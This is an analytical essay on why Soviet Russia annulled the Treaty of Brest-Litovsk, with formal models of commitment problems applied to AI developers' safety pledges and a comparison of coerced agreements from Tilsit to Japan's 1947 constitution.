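Russia had already conceded independence to Finland and Poland by its own acts. It recognised Finland around the start of 1918, two months before the treaty. On 29 August 1918 the Council of People's Commissars (1918) annulled the tsarist agreements with Prussia and Austria on the partition of Poland, citing the Polish nation's right to independence. The November decree did not reverse either decision. They lasted only partly because of goodwill. In the summer of 1920 the Red Army advanced almost to Warsaw, aiming to create a Soviet Poland, until the Polish army drove it back.

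The Baltic states had no such recognition from Moscow. On 15 November, two days after the decree, the Red Army set up a Western Army to recover the lost lands, and within weeks it had invaded all three countries. The Red Army was defeated. Estonia had help from the British navy and Finnish volunteers, while in Lithuania about 8,000 Lithuanian soldiers and 10,000 German volunteers faced a Soviet force of 18,000 to 20,000. The Baltic states thus remained separate from Russia, as Germany had dictated in March, but Germany's plan to make them client states under German princes collapsed with the German monarchy. Soviet Russia recognised Latvia's independence "for all future time" in their 1920 treaty, but the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

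Ukraine had the opposite outcome. Soviet leaders began planning an invasion in November and launched it in early January 1919. By the end of August they had lost most of the country again to anti-Bolshevik Russian armies and rebels among their former allies, and they needed another campaign to win it back. Belarus had declared independence under German occupation but had no army able to hold the country, and the Red Army took most of it as the Germans left. Poland then took the western part of both countries. All the parties had claimed to respect self-determination, but it did not decide the result in either country.

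The southern frontier terms were the first part of the treaty that Russia denounced, but they were among the parts that came closest to surviving. The government of the South Caucasus refused to recognise the treaty, according to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the Ottoman Empire had to take the three districts by force. It had to leave them after its defeat. Armenia then held Kars until a Turkish nationalist army captured it in the autumn of 1920. The next year the Soviet side accepted a border close to the one it had rejected in 1918, because Turkey now held most of the ground and the two governments wanted each other's support against the Allies.

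The indemnity was the easiest promise to escape, since Russia only had to stop paying. The Allies' interest in the gold already delivered did not revive Germany's claim to the rest. Before November, Russia had hardly met its duties to disband the army and refrain from propaganda, so cancelling them changed little.

### Why Russia annulled the treaty when it did

There are five possible explanations, and most are partly true. They predict different things about when Russia would break the treaty, with whom, and which promises it would drop.

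If **duress at the signing** was the main cause, Russia should have disowned the treaty for that reason as soon as it dared, while keeping whatever it had agreed to more freely. Russia's complaint of coercion was certainly sincere. The Fourth All-Russian Soviet Congress' *Resolution of the Fourth All-Russian (Extraordinary) Soviet Congress* (1918) called the peace "coercive" in the very text that ratified it, and explained that Russia had no army. But the complaint was as good in March as in November, so it cannot explain the eight months between. Nor did Russia spare the August agreement, which it had signed under weaker pressure and with more in return. Finland and Poland fit this explanation better, because Russia had accepted their independence on its own account and did not take that back in the decree. Duress gave the Bolsheviks a justification they believed in. (Whether it also gave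 them a legal one is a separate matter.)

If a **prior breach** had led Russia to withdraw, we would expect it to have protested, suspended its own duties and named the violation when it withdrew. This fits the break with the Ottoman Empire fairly well, but not Russia's dealings with Germany. On 26 April, the Soviet foreign commissar, Chicherin, complained in *Chicherin to German Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1918) that German troops were advancing on Kursk and Voronezh and had entered the Crimea. In July, he called the German-Turkish advance on Baku a violation of the treaty in his *Note from Chicherin to the German Consul in Moscow* (1918). Russia still signed the supplementary treaties with Germany the following month.

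Even Russia's break with the Ottomans depended partly on circumstances, since Russia could have denounced the treaty for breach in the spring. Germany had promised not to help the Ottomans if fighting broke out in the Caucasus beyond agreed lines. Hayruni, in *Die türkische Invasion in den Südkaukasus*, argues that the two allies were competing to exploit the region economically, and that Germany's objections to the Ottoman advance had little to do with concern for the Armenians. Russia could therefore denounce the treaty with the Ottomans without much fear of a German attack.

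The Bolsheviks credited **the fall of the German government** with ending the treaty. On that view, the treaty bound Russia to the Kaiser's regime, and should have lasted as long as the regime did and ended soon after it. The timing fits, since the decree came four days after the revolution in Berlin. The revolution also badly weakened the German army in the east, where soldiers formed councils and wanted to go home. But the Allies had included the clause on Brest-Litovsk in the terms they handed to the German delegates on 8 November, while Wilhelm was still emperor, so the old government would have had to sign it too. The new government also kept the Soviet embassy out, so it was hardly working with the Bolsheviks to end the treaty.

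If a **shift in power** explains the annulment, Russia should have broken with each enemy once that enemy could no longer punish it, and recovered only what nobody else was strong enough to hold. Most of the record fits this. In March the party congress had secretly let the leadership decide when to make the break. Russia stopped paying gold before it annulled the treaty. After the annulment decree, the new borders depended heavily on which armies could hold them.

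The one awkward fact is that Russia waited almost six weeks after Germany was visibly beaten in early October. Going by Lenin's speeches, it waited because the German army in the east was still intact and he feared that it might join forces with the Allies. Russia's decision depended on Germany's strength in Riga and Kiev, which lasted longer than its strength in France.

The last possible cause is **the action of the Allies**. The evidence that this was the main cause is mixed. The treaty would have ended whatever Russia did, because the Allies demanded that Germany renounce it. But the settlement mostly did not follow their wishes. They took the gold, but could not keep the Bolsheviks out of Ukraine or Turkey out of Kars. The Allies also produced two of the other causes, since their victory broke Germany's power and helped to bring down its government, so the causes are hard to weigh separately.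 Given what the congress had authorised, Russia would probably have annulled the treaty that winter even without clause XV, but very probably not if Germany had won in the west.

Clause XV makes 1918 a poor test of whether a promise made under pressure survives once the pressure ends. Germany had already signed away its right to enforce the treaty when Russia annulled it, so we cannot tell from this case how Russia would have treated a weakened Germany that still insisted on it. The Ottoman Empire came closer to that position in October. It was failing but still claimed the treaty frontier, and Lenin was prepared to discuss that frontier if he could have Baku.

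## When keeping a promise pays: formal models of shifting power

The annulment leaves open how Russia would have treated a weakened Germany that still demanded its gold. Economists and political scientists model such problems by specifying what a party gets from keeping a promise and from breaking it, then working out when the better choice changes. Nobody can measure most of these quantities for Russia in 1918 or for an AI company now, so the models are mainly useful for showing which quantities matter.

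### The cost of keeping and the cost of breaking

Suppose that keeping a promise costs a party c. If it breaks the promise, somebody punishes it with probability p, and the punishment costs it L. It may also lose something automatically, such as a deposit, worth b. A party that weighs only these costs keeps its promise when

c ≤ pL + b

Let c be 10 and L be 40, with no deposit. If the chance of punishment is 0.5, the party loses 20 on average by breaking the promise and 10 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise. If the chance falls to 0.1, the party loses only 4 on average by breaking the promise, so it breaks it, even though the punishment is as harsh as before. The choice flips at p = 0.25. A deposit of 8 raises the average loss from breaking the promise to 12, so the party keeps it again.

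A shift in bargaining power can change any of these numbers. In the autumn of 1918, Germany was losing its ability to punish Russia, which lowered both p and L. Competitive pressure instead raises c, the cost of keeping the promise. With p back at 0.5, the promise fails once c exceeds 20. Only the deposit works without someone later deciding to act.

For AI pledges, the weakest term is probably p, because a developer may go unpunished if it rewrites a pledge whose terms allow changes. A deposit would protect such a pledge only if the developer lost the deposit for weakening the pledge as well as for breaking it.

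### Agreements without an enforcer

The loss L can be a fine, but it is often the value of a relationship that a breach would end. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) studies agreements in which no outsider intervenes and each party decides for itself whether to continue. A party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

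Suppose a relationship is worth 2 a year to a party that values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. All the future years together are then worth 18, so the party would lose by breaking the agreement for a one-off gain of 10. But if it comes to believe that the relationship has only an even chance of surviving each year, the future is worth about 1.6 and the party takes the 10. This can happen before the partner becomes any weaker. Russia's gold payments fit this pattern, since by late October 1918 Russia had little reason to expect that Germany would still be around to trade land for gold.

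*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009) begins with Machiavelli's advice that a ruler should not keep a promise that goes against his interest "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

The timing of rewards also affects whether a party keeps its promise. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) analyses a series of agreements in which one party can commit to the current terms and the other can renege. Every efficient series eventually reaches the terms that are best for the party able to renege. Roughly, the prospect of good terms later gives that party a reason to keep the agreement in the meantime. Publicity on signing day rewards a developer up front, and the developer keeps that benefit whatever it does next. A government contract that comes up for renewal each year would give it more reason to keep its pledge.

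A party can also create b deliberately, by handing over something that it will lose if it breaks its word. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson called this a hostage, after the relatives whom rulers once gave up to guarantee treaties. In business it might be a deposit, or equipment that has value only while the contract lasts. The main danger for the giver is that the holder will keep the hostage even if the giver honors its promise, so the best hostages are worth much more to the giver than to the holder.

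The occupied land east of the Berezina worked somewhat like a hostage in 1918, since Germany was to return it in stages as Russia paid. This arrangement stopped giving Russia a reason to pay once Germany could no longer hold the land and Russia could hope to get it back for nothing. A hostage held by the coercer therefore does little to secure a promise if the coercer collapses, and a neutral holder would be safer.

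### Why an expected shift matters before it comes

The parties often see a shift in power coming, and this affects what they will agree to. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. They may misjudge each other because each hides or exaggerates its strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the settlement. The second is a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot credibly promise today what it will have reason to break tomorrow.

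*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which this problem causes a breakdown. Two parties divide a benefit of size 1 in every period. A benefit in the next period is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). At any time t, either party can use force to lock in an expected payoff, M₁(t) for party 1 or M₂(t) for party 2, but force destroys part of what they are dividing. Party 1 is weak now and will be stronger in the next period.

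To prevent an attack, party 1 must offer party 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of this period's benefit, which is 1. For the periods after that, it can credibly promise only what would be left once it had taken as much as it could then get by force, or δ[B − M₁(t+1)] in today's terms. If these two amounts together come to less than M₂(t), party 2 does better to attack while it is strong. Rearranging gives Powell's inequality:

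δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much power shifts towards party 1 in one period, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. Peace fails when the shift is larger than the saving.

For example, let δ be 0.9, so that B is 10, and let fighting destroy a fifth of everything. If party 1 has a 20 per cent chance of winning now, it can lock in 1.6 by fighting and party 2 can lock in 6.4, so avoiding the fight saves 2. If party 1's chance rises to 30 per cent next period, the left side is only 0.56, which is less than the saving, and they can settle. If it rises to 70 per cent, the left side is 3.44, which is more than the saving, so party 2 attacks. Party 1 would willingly make concessions to avoid this, but the most it can credibly offer is 4.96, less than the 6.4 party 2 can lock in by fighting.

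Soviet Russia was in party 1's position in March 1918, since Lenin wanted a breathing space in which to grow stronger. Germany had good reason to discount Russia's promises, and it mostly demanded land, which it could hold at once. It also tried to stop the shift in power itself, through the clause dissolving the Russian army.

Expecting to escape also changes what the weaker party will sign. Suppose it would lose 30 immediately by refusing an ultimatum, or 10 a year for ten years by accepting. A party that expects to bear all ten years of losses refuses, unless it discounts the future heavily. A party that expects to escape after one year signs, and would do so even if the term were fifty years. A signature on very harsh terms is therefore weak evidence that the signer means to keep them. Lenin said much the same when he offered to sign a treaty a hundred times more humiliating. If-then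 rules for AI raise a similar difficulty. Most of the losses they impose come later, so a developer that expected to revise them could accept a strict rule and lose little more than under a lenient one.

Powell's argument bears on whether a government should accept a pledge instead of passing a law. If it expects developers to become harder to regulate, perhaps because it will depend on their models, it has a reason to legislate early, even if an early law is clumsy. When both parties are patient, a breakdown is certain if Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the benefit that acting now destroys and Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning. If a hasty law wasted a fifth of the benefit, the government should still prefer it to a pledge when it expected its own chance of prevailing to fall by more than 25 percentage points. The model applies only loosely here, since a legislature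 that waits can still act later. The same logic is more alarming between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Some concessions themselves shift power. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which giving up land today makes the next demand harder to resist. As long as each concession changes the military balance only slightly, the weaker side keeps yielding and nobody fights. Bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance a great deal. A pause in AI development might work the same way. A developer loses little by pausing for a month but could permanently lose its lead by pausing for a year, so a promise of a long pause is much harder to believe.

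Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this kind of theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, since a rising party that survives a war can still grow stronger afterwards. The objection fits 1918 well, because Germany's attack left in place a Soviet government that could recover and expected to.

### Two developers and one promise

Rival developers put pressure on each other, so each one's best choice depends on its rivals as well as on a government's threats. Suppose two of them, A and B, have promised to test their models fully before release. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

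| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. A does better by breaking the promise in either case, and so does B, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

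If a developer loses 3 only when it breaks the promise while the other keeps it, the lone breaker's payoff falls from 5 to 2. That is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the promise, so neither developer has a reason to break first. The expected loss has to be at least 2. A loss of 1 is too small because the lone breaker still gets 4. A loss of 3 that follows only half of all breaches also fails, because it lowers the average payoff by just 1.5, to 3.5.

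Even the loss of 3 does not rule out the bad outcome. If A expects B to break the promise, A still does better to break it too, because the loss no longer applies. A competitor clause, which makes a pledge depend on what rival developers do, can produce the same two stable outcomes. It spares a careful developer from being the only one to hold back, but a false belief about a rival can make the arrangement collapse. If an outside body imposed the loss for every breach, whatever the rival had done, keeping the promise would always be the better choice.

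Repeating the game can replace the outside body. If the developers play repeatedly, and each would respond to a breach by never keeping the promise again, a developer that breaks it gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. By Telser's rule, it keeps the promise if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary business, because a developer that believes the race will soon produce a permanent winner expects few later rounds in which to bear that loss.

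### Models of the AI race

The best-known early model is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives each team's expected payoff when n teams are equally likely to win:

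S/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)S/n

Here S is the expected level of safety, and e is enmity, or how much worse off a team is if a rival wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If e is zero, the expression reduces to S, so a team has no reason to give up safety for speed. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and taking risks to win becomes much more attractive.

In *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. More surprisingly, giving teams information about one another can too. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to what the others do. The model explains why developers might want a mutual promise, but it includes nothing that would make them keep it.

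Han and colleagues added promises to their model of the AI race. In the earlier version, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers compete in pairs and either always or never take precautions. They tend to copy whoever does well, rather than calculate the best choice. A developer that takes no precautions works faster, but risks losing everything it has gained. If it works one and a half times as fast and the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would do better if all took precautions, but the population drifts towards unsafe work.

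In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) then let each pair of developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and either the partner or an institution slows down a developer that signs and then cheats. Unsafe work became rarer in the conflict range. At the lower end of that range, the most successful developers signed, worked safely with other signatories, punished cheats and took risks against anyone who refused to sign. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated.

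The title may be more reassuring about AI pledges than the results justify. Developers in this model can choose whether to sign, but signatories face a penalty for cheating. Most actual pledges leave both signing and compliance to the company. The results support voluntary agreements with penalties. When punishment is inefficient, some developers sign and then cheat, which suggests what happens without penalties. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added developers that adjust to their rivals' behaviour and found that competition can favour conditional risk-taking. They built that model to interpret a laboratory experiment, which belongs with the other experimental evidence.

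Models from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to restrain developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it is not, because a disaster that would hurt both players equally cancels out of each one's calculation, so they race however likely the disaster is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium can be in the self-interest of a frontrunner and a laggard. This result depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage, which has much the same role as enmity in the 2013 model.

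Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that whether two competing firms can sustain a safe pace depends partly on the level of danger. In their model, each firm can change speed at any time and see the other's progress. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a constant rate g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the effective hazard rate, which summarises the danger, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a strategy of pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. Between the two limits, both are stable.

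With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. A leader that slows down to let its rival catch up does well if the rival then slows down too. If the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, so slowing down alone is a mistake. When both firms pace, the threat of a permanent race can keep them pacing without government involvement.

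Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about pledges. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower work is safer, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the sum is about 8.3 per cent. Under a rule binding all three labs, 0.25 per cent would be enough to justify the delay, because no lab would lose ground to another.

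In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule extends the work to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6 per cent. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race either.

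The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The conclusion about pledges also depends on each lab choosing one pace for the whole period, so none can retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh allow retaliation and find that restraint can last. Gan's pessimism therefore applies best to pledges where rivals cannot detect a breach or retaliate against it.

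*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, deals with monitoring. In its model, two countries agree to pause AI development, and each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A secret breach is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but one detected in time leads to an open race worth 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. For the two developers in the table, the same calculation gives 50 per cent if a detected breach leads both to break the promise.

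But detection helps only if there is time to respond, and that time shrinks as computing power grows during the pause. A secret programme by the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but only 5.7 months two years later. The monitoring needed to deter it becomes more expensive, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains workable until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, no agreement is ever workable. These dates rest on invented payoffs, so they matter less than the mechanism, which shows how a country can lose bargaining power while the visible gap between the two sides stays the same.

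Powell also noted that deterrence costs money, which most models of war ignore. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship. A party that must spend money to enforce a promise may stop even while it is still strong enough to enforce it.

### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these models assume that the parties know the payoffs. Powell did this to separate commitment problems from misjudgement, but real disputes usually involve both. The Bolshevik leaders disagreed about whether a pause would strengthen or weaken Russia. AI developers face a similar problem when their tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would see no way to sustain a safe pace, while a rival that put it at 1.2 would expect that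 pace to hold. Both could be acting sensibly and still fail to cooperate. Each would also have a reason to misstate its beliefs, a problem that belongs to the first of Fearon's two causes of war.

The models also mostly treat each party as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this in a model where one faction controls a state. The faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if fighting improves its own chances of staying in power. Divisions within a party can also decide whether it keeps its promises. Germany's diplomats wanted to preserve the August 1918 agreement while its generals were undermining it, and the Bolsheviks accepted the ultimatum only because four opponents of Lenin's policy abstained. In a company, investors may be worse off if a pledge is kept, and staff who care about safety may be worse off if it is broken. A new chief executive could reverse the company's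 decision about the pledge even if its bargaining power had not changed.

The assumption that breaches are visible is probably the least realistic one for AI. Fudenberg and Koh test part of it by letting firms develop models in secret for a fixed time before release. Pacing survives any delay when the danger is high enough, but fails even with a short delay when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is short, because a longer one lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival can react. This qualifies the 2013 finding that information is dangerous. Although knowing who is ahead can encourage a team to take risks, a team can respond to a broken promise only if it knows about the breach.

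Even in that version, the rival eventually learns exactly what happened. With an AI pledge, it may never find out. Under most safety frameworks the developer itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold, so a rival could see the finished model and still not know whether the developer had broken its promise. If the rival ignores doubtful cases, p falls and cheating becomes worthwhile. If it responds to every suspicious release by dropping its own pledge, it will sometimes end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

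## Other agreements made under pressure, from 1807 to 1947

The models identify what a party should weigh when deciding whether to keep a forced promise, but testing them takes more than one case. Brest-Litovsk shows that a state can annul a treaty within days of its coercer's defeat, but not how often states do so or whether Russia would have behaved differently under lighter terms.

### The trouble with famous examples

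The historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that makers of American foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly", as quoted in an essay on the History News Network. According to *Lessons of the Past* (2010), Farnam Street's summary of the book, May found that they seize on the first parallel that comes to mind and overlook the differences. They also tend to be a generation behind, as when they chose isolation in the 1930s, a policy that would have suited the years before the First World War.

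Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that analogies shape leaders' decisions rather than only helping to sell them afterwards, because leaders make sense of a new crisis by matching it to a familiar one. At a White House meeting in July 1965, for example, Henry Cabot Lodge compared staying out of Vietnam to appeasing Hitler at Munich. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that few officials have time to study the past, so most rely on what they have absorbed passively.

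Brest-Litovsk is easy to remember because it ended suddenly and in public, while agreements that the parties still keep have no such ending to remember. Remembering only the broken ones makes forced promises seem more fragile than they are. The *Treaty of Paris of 1856*, which ended the Crimean War, contains an example of each kind. Historians have written at length about Russia's repudiation of the treaty's Black Sea clauses. Article XXXIII annexed a separate convention that barred Russia from fortifying the Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland. Russia did fortify them during the First World War, but ten states renewed the ban in 1921 and the islands are still demilitarised.

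History is still worth consulting. War on the Rocks quotes Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". Comparing several cases on the same points at least makes the differences harder to overlook. The six below are well known, and nobody drew them at random, so they can suggest which conditions matter but not how often forced agreements last. (Statistical studies are better suited to that.)

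| Agreement | Pressure | Main terms | Monitoring | What shifted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilsit and Paris, 1807–08 | French occupation of Prussia | Loss of about half of Prussia's territory; an indemnity; an army of at most 42,000 | French garrisons in Prussian fortresses | Napoleon lost his army in Russia | Prussia declared war in 1813 |
| Black Sea clauses, 1856 | Russia's defeat in the Crimean War | No naval arsenals and only a few light warships | Foreign consuls in the ports | Prussia was defeating France | Russia repudiated them in 1870; the powers abolished them in 1871 |
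| Frankfurt, 1871 | France's defeat and partial occupation | Loss of Alsace and part of Lorraine; five billion francs | German troops stayed until France paid | Little until 1914 | France paid early and recovered the land after 1918 |
| Versailles arms limits, 1919 | Germany's defeat and the threat of invasion | An army of 100,000; no tanks, military aircraft or submarines | Allied inspectors until 1927 | The Allies withdrew and disagreed among themselves | Germany evaded them, then repudiated them in 1935 |
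| Washington naval limits, 1922 | The cost of a building race | Japan's battleship tonnage held to 60 per cent of America's or Britain's | Reports on new ships, which were hard to hide | Opponents of the limits took over Japan's navy | Japan gave notice in 1934; the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Japan's constitution, 1947 | American occupation | No armed forces | Occupation officials, later Japanese courts and voters | The United States came to want an armed Japan | Unamended in 2026, though Japan has armed forces |

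### Two capped armies

Lenin cited the 1807 Treaty of Tilsit as his precedent for signing at Brest-Litovsk, and it fits well. Prussia lost territory at Tilsit, and a convention of September 1808 added an indemnity of 140 million francs and capped its army at 42,000 men. Prussia kept roughly to the cap, but it trained recruits briefly and sent them home as a reserve. Patriotic writers later exaggerated how many men this produced, but the cap covered only soldiers in service, so it did little to stop the number of trained civilians from growing.

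In 1812 Prussia even sent a corps to join Napoleon's invasion of Russia. At the end of December, after the invasion had failed, the commander of that corps made a truce with the Russians without his king's permission. Prussia declared war on France the following March. As in 1918, the weaker party obeyed in public, prepared in private and broke away once the stronger party was failing.

The Allies of 1919 knew this history. They made German soldiers enlist for twelve years so that Germany could not build up a reserve by passing men quickly through a small army. *Treaty of London (1871)* quotes the historian M. S. Anderson, who thought that no state since Russia in 1856 had been forced to accept so flagrant a limit on its military freedom. Germany responded by moving some of the forbidden work abroad. During the 1920s, under democratic governments and well before Hitler, it trained pilots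 and tank crews in Soviet Russia.

Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, eight years after the inspectors left and nearly five years after the last occupying troops did. The Council of the League of Nations condemned Germany in April for repudiating a treaty on its own authority. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, far more than Versailles allowed.

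### A debt paid early

France hated the peace it signed at Frankfurt in May 1871, but it finished paying the indemnity in September 1873, about six months ahead of schedule. German troops occupied part of eastern France and withdrew in stages as France paid. The French government borrowed the money from the public in two large loans.

Unlike the land-for-gold exchange of August 1918, this exchange was completed, because Germany remained strong throughout the two years and France could raise the money quickly. The obligation ended before bargaining power had time to shift. But France had to keep accepting the loss of Alsace and part of Lorraine indefinitely. It never accepted the loss in spirit, but it started no war to recover the territory and regained it only after a war that Germany had declared.

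Most of what a safety framework requires resembles the loss of Alsace more than the indemnity, because the developer has to keep complying. For example, a promise to hold back dangerous models is never completed, unlike a promise to produce a report.

### The Black Sea, 1856 to 1871

The Crimean War peace closed the Black Sea to warships "in perpetuity" and banned naval arsenals on the Russian and Ottoman coasts. Each empire could keep a few light vessels there, and neither could change that arrangement without the other signatories' consent. The clauses formally bound both empires equally, but the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, explained why they did not do so in practice in a circular translated in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*. The Ottoman Empire could keep unlimited warships just outside the Black Sea, in the Straits and the Aegean, and the rule that shut foreign warships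 out of the Straits applied only in peacetime. In a war, Russia's southern coast would be open to attack.

Mosse (1961), in *The End of the Crimean System*, describes a Russian government that tried for years to get rid of the clauses while British diplomats guarded them closely. In June 1870 the British ambassador in St Petersburg had "no doubt" that Russia would demand their abolition at the first good opportunity. That opportunity came within months, when France, which had promised with Britain and Austria to uphold the treaty, was losing a war to Prussia. Otto von Bismarck, who directed Prussian policy, was willing to support Russia but advised waiting a few weeks until France was defeated. Gorchakov issued his circular on 31 October without waiting.

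He argued that other powers had already breached the treaty. They had allowed the Danubian principalities, the core of modern Romania, to depart from its terms and had let foreign warships into the Black Sea, as *Russia and the Treaty of 1856* sets out. Russia would therefore drop the clauses that restricted it and keep the rest.

The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, answered on 10 November in a letter that survives in Papers Past's *Earl Granvill's Reply to Brunnow*. Without addressing whether the clauses were fair, he argued that only the signatories together could release Russia from them. If each state could decide alone that others had broken a treaty and that it was therefore free, he wrote, it would be "bound only to itself". He added that Britain would not have refused to examine the clauses if Russia had asked.

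It is uncertain whether a Russian request would have worked. A semi-official Vienna newsletter said it would have, according to a telegram in *The Treaty of 1856*. Gorchakov told the British ambassador that Britain would never have yielded to a request but was too prudent to fight over something already done. Mosse thinks Gorchakov had a point.

Both governments then looked for a way out. In his next note, also in Papers Past, Gorchakov declined to argue about "strict right", and The Spectator reported that he now said his declaration concerned a theoretical principle "without immediate application". Bismarck offered to mediate, and a conference opened in London in January 1871. At its first meeting the powers signed a protocol declaring that no state could free itself from a treaty or alter it without the other parties' consent. On 13 March they signed a treaty abolishing the clauses. Granville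 told the House of Lords that day, according to Hansard, that in exchange the Sultan could open the Straits to friendly warships in peacetime if he needed them to uphold the rest of the 1856 treaty.

Russia got what it wanted, so the protocol can look like a face-saving fiction. Some British statesmen no longer believed in the clauses, including Lord Russell, a former prime minister, who privately called them "too degrading to a Power like Russia". But Russia had to attend a conference, sign a condemnation of its own method and accept new rights for the Ottoman Empire.

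British power may explain even these concessions. The British envoy had suggested to Bismarck that Britain would fight. William Gladstone, the prime minister, complained that this "had not the slightest foundation", but Granville replied that their whole success had come from "the belief that we would go to war". A rule against unilateral release thus had some effect while other states believed that somebody might enforce it.

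Russia hardly used the freedom it had won. A senior official had told the Prussian envoy beforehand that Russia was unlikely to refortify Sevastopol or keep a strong squadron. When it fought the Ottoman Empire in 1877, it still had almost no Black Sea fleet. It had wanted to remove a humiliation more than to build ships. A developer might likewise drop a pledge with no immediate plan to do what the pledge forbade, and observers could not tell from its conduct why it had dropped the pledge.

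### The Washington naval limits

The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty were in the position closest to that of AI developers, because they were rivals and no army was forcing them to sign. Japan had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval limits. One of the treaty's stated purposes was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament", according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

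President Warren Harding also planned a threat. He would talk sweetly to the other powers, but if they refused, he would tell them, "God damn you, it's a race!" He may not have been able to carry out the threat, since Congress was unlikely to pay for the whole programme. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who headed Japan's delegation, still saw an advantage in a bargain. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he reasoned that if Japan accepted limits, the United States would have to shrink its own fleet, which threatened Japan.

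The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships, which included battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the powers agreed not to start building any for ten years. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, which would leave an American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan without a strong base nearby. American codebreakers had read Japanese cables during the talks, so the American delegates knew roughly what Japan would accept.

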